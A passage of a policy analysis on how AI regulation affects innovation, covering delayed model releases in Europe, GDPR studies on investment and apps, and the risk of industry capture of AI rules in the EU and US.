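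The researchers used public sources to judge the main reason for each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. In the EU that means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Models that handle images, audio or video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

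Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model. The worst case in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, which ranked first in the world in spring 2024 while Europeans waited 71 days for the web app. European developers could build products on it from the first day, though. Meta had the worst record, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Delays have also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held back a public release from the EU or the UK. Some new models went only to selected partners, and American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

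The study is weakest on causes. A company that isn't ready to launch in Europe has a reason to blame the regulator, and public sources will often repeat its explanation. The 11% figure also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. The data include only ten months of the AI Act's GPAI duties and none of their enforcement. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

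Comparing the EU with the UK could help to detect them, because the UK has similar data protection law but no AI Act. The gap between the two was four percentage points before enforcement of the AI Act began, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive data protection enforcement and slower guidance. If the gap widens from August 2026, the AI Act would be an obvious possible explanation.

### Products withheld from the EU

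In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software update. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple said the DMA would require it to give any rival assistant direct access to user data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to introduce a solution over 18 months. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the DMA stopped it from launching.

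The AI Act was almost certainly not the reason Apple delayed Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, people in the EU would still get Siri AI on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset. The AI Act does not distinguish between an iPhone and a Mac, but the Commission has applied the DMA's platform duties to the iPhone and iPad operating systems and not to the Mac's.

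Regulation may not fully explain the delay of Siri AI in Europe. By early November, Apple was calling the talks constructive, but Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), a German commentary, argues that the product was probably unfinished, since the test version still lacked many languages, including German, and that the law was a convenient excuse. Its forecast of a European launch in spring 2027 is a guess.

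Earlier cases also have mixed causes. OpenAI left the EU and the UK out when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, as Fortune (2025) noted in an article blaming European rules. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it cannot explain the British delay. OpenAI brought Sora to both markets within three months. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed a different law for each company: the DMA for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. None of the AI Act's duties applied yet in November 2024, so OpenAI was at most reacting to future duties.

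Meta's case shows how data protection law can hold back a model. In May 2024, Meta sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected. Ireland's data protection regulator said the plan broke the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA, and Meta paused it. Meta then kept its next multimodal Llama model out of Europe, citing the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

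Some people think such delays show the law is working properly. A spokesman for the consumer organisation BEUC, quoted in TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, said companies should make new products comply before they reach the EU, and legislation should not be changed to suit the products. X agreed to stop training its Grok model on the public posts of EU users after the Irish regulator took it to court, a protection Americans did not get. A count of delays includes only what Europeans lost and omits benefits like this one.

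### Start-ups, funding and hiring

Surveys of small companies show much larger problems than GovAI's release data do. ACT, a trade association for app makers, found that six in ten technology start-ups and small firms in the EU and UK faced delayed access to frontier models. Nearly 60% of developers there reported late launches, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules.

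The two sources can both be right. A firm that had to wait for one model in the past few years can truthfully report delayed access, even if nine models in ten arrived on time. But respondents were judging how rules affected their own business, in a survey for an association that lobbies on those rules. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* adds that about 60% of European developers had cut no features, and that data handling and safety checks explained most of the cuts. The survey also combines the EU with the UK, so it cannot isolate the effect of a law that only the EU has.

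Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes an older survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU. Their answers suggested that at least a third of AI systems might count as high-risk, compared with the 5% to 15% that the Commission had assumed. If founders were too pessimistic, some may have given up on products that the law would hardly have affected. That would be a real harm caused by the Act, though clearer guidance could have avoided much of it.

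New AI start-ups became rarer in the EU relative to the US after the Commission published its draft in April 2021, but approvals and patent filings for AI medical products show no lasting change. The start-up figures are the most direct sign that the Act may have done harm, but a comparison of only two economies cannot separate the draft's effect from the effects of other events. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the war in Ukraine raised European energy prices, and ChatGPT set off an investment boom centred on San Francisco.

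Data on hiring and funding are even harder to interpret. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines an index of AI hiring in 27 countries. Its median was positive from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, and then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. These figures are weak evidence for or against the AI Act. The median was negative while legislators were negotiating the law and recovered in the year it entered into force, but the technology industry was cutting jobs worldwide in 2022 and 2023, the two worst years for the index.

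A few very large deals also dominate the funding totals. The same paper finds that IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% in EU member states alone, because most of the money came from one combination of investor and country. Within the EU, that funding had not risen above its 2021 level. Worldwide, very large deals made up about 73% of AI investment by value, so one company's fundraising can change a continent's trend.

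### Venture capital after the GDPR

The GDPR has been in force long enough for proper studies of its effects. Like the AI Act, it covers all sectors, applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, and allows fines based on worldwide turnover.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American technology ventures before and after the GDPR took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that investment in the two places would have moved in parallel without the law. If American deals rise by 10% and European deals fall by 5%, the estimated effect of the law is the whole 15-point gap.

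According to a press release on PR Newswire about the analysis, the main results were 26.1% fewer monthly deals in the EU and 33.8% less money raised per deal. If American deals rose from 100 to 110 a month and European deals would otherwise have done the same, the estimate implies about 81 European deals instead of 110. If the average deal also shrank by a third, the total raised would have fallen by about half.

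That is a very large effect for a privacy law, and the method may exaggerate it. If some investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison would count that money twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the US. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect, according to INFORMS, which published the final version of the study, and investors might still have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. Wagman acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, a group involved in promoting the results, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

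Some of the evidence that the law caused the losses comes from their pattern. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found the largest effects among newer ventures, those that rely on data, and those that sell to consumers. A privacy law should hurt these ventures most, while a general decline in European technology would probably have spread more evenly.

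A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, handled the comparison problem more carefully. It compared industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the US, so anything that hurt all European start-ups equally doesn't affect the result. In the data-dependent European industries, it found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that involved American investors and no EU investors. This figure covers only one kind of deal, so it doesn't replace the earlier estimate, but it supports the claim that the GDPR put some investors off.

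NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a digest of that study, shows that, in the raw numbers, European investors also made fewer deals in American start-ups after the GDPR. The law affects an American start-up only if it handles Europeans' data, so a general shortage of European venture money may explain part of the decline.

Jia and colleagues found that the GDPR affected investment much less after the EU adopted it in 2016 than after it took effect in 2018. If investors react to the AI Act in the same way, the years studied so far would show little effect, and the main effect of the frontier duties would begin to appear only now that the Commission can enforce them.

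### Apps after the GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps halved in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the value they got from apps.

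The loss is so large because nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed. If a law halves the number of attempts, it also removes some of the hits. Most of the missing apps would have had no users, so a regulator might wrongly conclude that the law had done no damage.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the claim that the GDPR drove a third of all apps out of Google Play. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps had to meet a newer technical standard, and it then removed many outdated ones in its first large clean-up in ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shrank by only about 3% between the second and third quarters of 2018. Europe also brought in less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European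 law had such a large effect.

This is a strong objection to the exit figure. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and concluded that the dates did not match, but the Oxford researchers say Janßen's team overlooked the clean-up. The objection is weaker for the fall in new apps, because deleting old apps does not stop anyone from launching new ones. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter review and new search method could explain part of that fall, but they do not estimate how much. They accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

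The estimate also leaves out the privacy people gained. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (NBER, 2022) reports that European apps became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues do not claim to measure the value of that privacy, so their results cannot show whether the law was worth its cost.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties at once, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021) and found that the share of firms producing patents falls sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when demand for their products rises, but those just below the threshold respond much less. A company with 49 employees has less reason to pursue an invention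 that would require hiring two more people, because it would then take on the extra duties.

Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Almost all the lost innovation was incremental. Firms just below the threshold were about as likely as others to produce radical inventions, presumably because a breakthrough is valuable enough to justify the extra duties.

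The comparison near the threshold is convincing because firms with 45 and 55 employees are otherwise similar. The 5.4% figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how the whole economy responds.

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could create a similar incentive to stay below it. On the assumptions used for Firm A and Firm B, a run of that size needs about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $14 million to rent. If following the Code of Practice costs $5 million per release, crossing the threshold adds more than a third to that bill. A small developer might well stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but Firm A would not, because its run is 30 times the threshold.

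### What testing before sale can add

Medical devices are the best comparison for a rule that makes companies test before they sell, because the US has regulated them more strictly than the EU for decades. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open arteries in the heart. The FDA generally required clinical trials showing that a new stent worked. European rules required only evidence of safety and basic performance, so new stents reached European hospitals earlier.

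Stricter testing delayed access and raised the cost of entering the market, but it also gave doctors better information. Grennan and Town found patterns in hospitals' purchases consistent with European doctors still learning about new stents that American doctors could judge from trials. They estimated that the American requirements were close to the level of testing that would give patients and manufacturers the greatest combined benefit, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. Europe has since tightened its device rules.

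In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA loosened its rules by moving some types of medical device into a lower risk class, which makes approval easier. Rogers compared these types with similar ones whose rules stayed the same. After the change, companies introduced more and better devices, new firms entered, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Small and inexperienced firms gained most. Deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell.

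Rogers attributes the improved safety to liability. Federal approval of the riskiest devices blocks many lawsuits, so manufacturers whose devices moved to a lower class faced a greater risk of being sued by injured patients. This supports the view that regulation and lawsuits can partly replace each other. But the FDA chose which devices to move, presumably types with good safety records, so the results don't show that relaxing the rules for a new and poorly understood device would be safe.

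Together, the two studies suggest that testing is worth its cost while a product is new and buyers cannot judge it for themselves, and worth less once they have experience with it. Buyers of frontier models cannot yet judge them in this way, at least for rare dangers. A business can find out within days whether a model writes good software, but it will never learn from ordinary use whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

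The AI Act may produce less of this benefit than American device rules did. The doctors who choose stents see the trial results, but only the AI Office sees a full model report, so customers can benefit from the report only if they trust the office to act on it.

### Capital, energy and a divided market

Critics of European regulation often point out that no EU company leads in frontier AI, and they frequently cite *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), Mario Draghi's report for the Commission. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised heavy and inconsistent regulation, including the GDPR and the AI Act, but he also described an economy with too little investment, expensive energy and a single market that works badly for technology companies. He reported that 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved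 their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US.

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined "Brussels effect", argues that Europe's lag in technology has little to do with its digital laws. She blames a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws and attitudes that punish failure, and the lack of an immigration policy that attracts skilled people. Google, Amazon and Facebook beat their European rivals long before the GDPR, which supports her case.

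Euronews (2026) puts annual venture investment in AI at $60 billion to $70 billion in the US and $7 billion to $8 billion in the EU. The EU's entire total would cover just the chip rental for about 18 training runs like Firm A's. The gap goes back well before the AI Act. *GDPR and Home Bias* counts 137 American venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013 and 11 in the EU.

Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Firm A's training run of 208 million chip-hours might use around 290 gigawatt-hours, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $23 million in the US. European prices would add $23 million to $47 million, which is five to nine times the assumed $5 million cost of following the Code. But electricity prices vary widely by location, and a European developer can rent chips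 in Norway or Texas.

A start-up in Texas can sell to more than 300 million people in one language under mostly similar business laws, while one in Portugal has to deal with many languages, tax systems and employment laws to reach a market of that size. Much of this fragmentation also comes from regulation, but harmonised EU legislation would reduce it.

Europe trains many good AI researchers, but American companies can offer them much higher pay and far more computing power. London's DeepMind, the most successful AI laboratory founded in Europe, has belonged to Google since 2014.

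These explanations of how the lag began are more convincing than the AI Act, because the lag predates the 2024 law. But they don't show that regulation is harmless now. A European start-up that already struggles to raise money is less able to absorb a new cost, and the GDPR studies suggest that regulation can make raising money harder. Bradford's argument also depends on treating digital laws separately from other regulation. The French evidence suggests that ordinary labour rules matter as well, and Europe has had data protection legislation since the 1990s.

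### Do light federal rules explain American leadership?

The lack of a federal AI law may have helped American developers, but it cannot explain much of their lead. Many countries, including every EU member, had no binding AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The UK still has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its largest frontier laboratory belongs to an American company. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, yet it is the closest competitor to the US. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds advanced model development and large-scale computing concentrated in a few countries, and those countries have scale in common.

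Where companies are based within the US also counts against the theory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, which has some of the country's strictest technology laws and was the first state to regulate frontier models. This suggests that investors and skilled engineers matter more to a developer than differences between state rules. It doesn't show that California's rules are harmless, because the companies settled there long before those laws.

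Lighter data rules are a more plausible source of US advantage than the lack of an AI law. The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so American companies could train on public posts and launch at home while European regulators were still asking questions. This probably let some products, such as Meta's, launch earlier. But Meta, Google and OpenAI could train on the same kinds of data wherever their offices were, and European privacy regulators could also investigate foreign companies. The advantage therefore went mainly to American users, who got new products first, and to companies whose home market was the US.

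US federal policy is not always light-touch either. An American start-up that had built its product on Fable lost access to it in June 2026 because of an export control directive, as did its European competitors.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

Most of these studies concern small companies, which regulation hurts mainly by adding fixed costs and deterring investors. Neither effect matters much to a developer that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run. The evidence from venture capital and apps therefore applies better to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will cover thousands of ordinary businesses, than to its duties for systemic-risk models.

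Funding for frontier developers has not visibly suffered. Mistral AI, a French company and the EU's leading developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the GPAI duties began to apply. One company's success cannot show that the law did not reduce investment, and Mistral might have raised more without it, but its investors knew the rules and still funded it.

The French study gives another reason for optimism because it found that size-based rules discouraged small improvements but left radical inventions largely unaffected. A model far ahead of its competitors is worth so much that a few million dollars in compliance costs will not stop anyone from building it. But a developer might skip a specialised European version of its model if each release needed its own report.

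Even very rich companies are sensitive to delay, which can easily cost Firm A more than compliance does. GovAI found that frontier developers hold back products when a law is unclear or a regulator objects. This is the most relevant evidence here because it concerns the frontier developers directly. Money does not solve the problem quickly, as Meta had the most delays and was one of the richest companies.

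Regulation of frontier models can also hurt small firms indirectly. A software company in Lisbon that builds on an American model loses time whenever the model arrives late, even if the company has no regulatory duties of its own. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, asked policymakers to consider such delays when designing AI rules. According to the same article, the EU's review of its copyright rules could make the most advanced models harder to get.

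The AI Act places the same obligations on a laboratory in Paris and one in San Francisco when they serve European customers, so moving abroad would not exempt a developer that still serves them. But the American laboratory can launch at home first and enter the European market later, while the French one probably depends on European customers from the start. The same rules can therefore be a greater burden for a European developer.

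## Who shapes the rules: the risk of regulatory capture

Companies have good reason to influence AI rules, because any rule helps some of them and costs others money. They are also hard to exclude from rulemaking, since they understand their own models better than any regulator does. Critics of both the EU and US approaches warn of regulatory capture, but they often use the term for any rule that a large company likes.

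### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation mainly benefits it. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public about $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per American, too little for most people to campaign about, but each refining company gained a great deal.

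Stigler noted that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He thought refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new company that entered the business. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control which rivals could enter. The US airline regulator, for instance, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. On this theory, leading AI developers should want a licence that newcomers would struggle to get.

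Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation*, point out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later writers diagnosed it too easily. A regulation can help an industry by accident, or because the industry and the public want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if someone can show three things:

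- a definition of the public interest that other people could challenge with evidence
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

An industry's motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's wish for supervision while supervising almost nothing. People have often cited his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it shows only what one lawyer predicted.

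Capture can also weaken or remove regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking regulators stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to national banks. People who accuse the EU of capture usually mean that its rules keep out small competitors, while critics of Washington mostly worry about corrosive capture.

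Some industry influence is probably unavoidable. Moss and Carpenter suspect that special interests make most regulation, and perhaps all of it, worse than it could be but still leave it better than nothing. They think influence makes a regulation harmful overall much less often. Evidence of influence is therefore more often a reason to repair a rule than to abolish it.

Companies can influence officials by lobbying, funding election campaigns, and supplying technical information that officials cannot easily check. People move between companies and government, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry may regulate it leniently. Even an honest regulator may start to see problems as the industry does after years of dealing with the same people.

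### What researchers have found about AI

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry might capture AI policy in the US. The table lists the ways of gaining influence that the experts named most often.

| Form of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
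| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural influence through high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They seem to have been less worried about rules that keep out competitors. But these were the opinions of 17 people, interviewed before any of the state frontier laws had passed.

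In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for signs of influence in news articles published around large international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The study is useful as a catalogue of methods but weaker as evidence of capture, because a news article about lobbying rarely shows whether the lobbying changed a rule.

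*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do little to support the theory that companies capture regulators by swamping them with technical material that nobody else can match.

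Their result applies only to written comments. A company that can explain its view to an official in person has less need to cite sources heavily in a public comment. Tran and colleagues also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials may discuss a company's comment at length only to help defend the rule in court.

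### How companies influenced the European rules

Industry lobbying on frontier models began before the AI Act was finished. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to the French developer Mistral and a shareholder in it. He argued publicly against strict rules for foundation models in 2023, the same year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct. The French government already wanted a national AI champion, so his move from government to industry doesn't show that Mistral caused the French position. The three countries also lost much of the argument, since the Act kept binding duties for the models.

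Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the process, which produced three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text in July 2025.

Model providers had better access to the experts than most other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that providers had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most others had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Act partly explains this difference, because Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society groups and academics a supporting role.

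The most disputed change concerned fundamental rights. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft made it optional for companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, and members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text requires providers to look for them, but does not include them among the four risks that every provider must examine.

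The changes to the Code are probably weak capture at most. The text moved in a direction that companies had lobbied for, but the drafters could have had good reasons for the change, since nobody has reliable tests for how a general model affects fundamental rights across a continent. The US government also objected to the drafts, which makes it harder to isolate the companies' influence. Meta's refusal to sign the final Code suggests that the largest companies did not get everything they wanted.

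JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the technical standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Companies that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that just over half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, including large American technology firms, while 9% came from civil society.

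Standards committees need engineers, and most engineers work for companies. Members usually pay for their own time and travel, which a company like Microsoft can afford more easily than a charity can. National standards bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission can refuse to give a standard legal effect. But the Commission relies on the committees to write the standards, so refusing one would leave companies without a standard to follow.

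In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act's high-risk rules and its duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk rules.

Political leaders had moved in the same direction. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause, and Mario Draghi had called for one on the high-risk rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went from calling for "simplification" to openly advocating deregulation in October 2025, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

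The companies' lobbying and the result both fit corrosive capture, but the technical standards were also late, and without them companies would not have known exactly how to comply with the high-risk rules. Companies held more than half the seats on the committee writing the standards, although that doesn't show that anyone delayed the work on purpose. The Commission did not postpone the duties for frontier models, which started on time in August 2025, so any capture was limited to the rules that mattered most to ordinary businesses.

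### Money and people in Washington

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. According to the companies' disclosure filings, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, gave it $12.5 million that year, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government. He also gave $11.9 million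 to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump.

Leading the Future spent money campaigning against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. This spending can also influence other legislators, who can see what happened to a colleague who wrote a frontier AI law.

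But AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. That is four times the $5 million assumed earlier as the cost of following the EU's Code for one release, so Anthropic presumably cares about much more than compliance costs. Brad Carson, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps run Public First Action. This connection is relevant to Americans for Responsible Innovation's views on legislation, because the largest known gift to Public First Action came from a developer the legislation would cover.

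Several senior US officials came from the industry or invested in it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the president's main AI adviser until March 2026. He co-wrote the July 2025 AI Action Plan and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. According to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026), all 13 appointees have a financial interest in the growth of AI, and five of them, including Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, are worth a combined $874 billion. The council only gives advice, but few of its members could profit from advising caution.

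People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Movement in both directions can spread useful knowledge, since a government that never hired from AI companies would have few people able to test a frontier model.

The AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* quotes the leaders of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, as saying the AI Action Plan was "written by Big Tech interests". Sacks's role gives the claim some support. But Trump had campaigned on reducing regulation, so his administration might well have written a similar plan without Sacks.

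The executive order of June 2026 shows that insiders do not always win. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Sacks led attempts to stop it but lost to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes another group around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos.

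### Who read the federal testing framework

Large developers knew about the testing plan before the public did. In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order that would have been mandatory under an early draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that sources at top AI companies said they were cooperating, and that the laboratories saw a need to avoid "more draconian steps". The final order was voluntary. It also cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

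In August the White House invited companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review the framework that puts the order into practice, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also attended the meetings and that the White House intended to give the details only to companies taking part. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out.

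This put the excluded companies at a practical disadvantage. A start-up whose model was unusually good at hacking could ask the NSA for a decision, but it would not know the terms of the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried such companies would stay out because they knew too little. That would also hurt security, since the government would miss some of the models it wanted to test.

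Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for national security.

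Five senators had already complained about the standards for restricting models. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they wanted answers about the administration's unpredictable treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), asked how the government decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict and gave officials 30 days to reply.

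### Do detailed rules protect rich companies?

Some argue that detailed rules entrench incumbents because the fixed cost of compliance weighs more on small companies. Large companies also have the staff to attend drafting meetings, where they can recommend their existing practices as the standard for everyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially exposed to this because the technology changes fast, officials know less than companies do, and a few firms control most of the resources.

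Other industries provide some evidence. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies are far better able than small innovators to afford the cost of proving that a medicine works, and many small American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. Established companies may also come to like rules they once opposed. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because newcomers would have to pay too.

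The main reply is that leading AI companies have mostly opposed such rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first frontier bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own company. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. In 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable models, which fits Stigler's theory well, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This record is hard to read as a consistent plan to shut out rivals.

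Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies in recent decades have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, and have instead used existing regulation to their advantage. He worries more that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may want a central AI regulator to protect their work from automation. If so, the regulator could be captured by groups that want less AI as well as by AI companies.

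Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California and New York do. Stigler himself found that politics often favours small firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. At the frontier, training is also a much higher barrier than paperwork, which costs Firm A only about 1% as much.

The claim is therefore weak for the top of the market, but stronger for companies like Firm B, which the EU's compute threshold covers even though its model is not among the best. It may also become more convincing the longer the rules are in place. OpenAI opposed state regulation before SB 53 passed, but in 2026 it asked California to strengthen that law. The company may have learned from the Hugging Face breach, but a developer that already has frameworks, monitors and a compliance team also has less to lose from stricter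 rules than a newcomer.

### Does discretion favour companies with access?

When officials decide case by case, a company needs to know what they are thinking, and the easiest way to find out is to talk to them. A developer that meets officials regularly can correct their mistakes, propose milder terms and prepare for a decision, which gives it an advantage over one that reads about the decision in the news. Secrecy increases the advantage because outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

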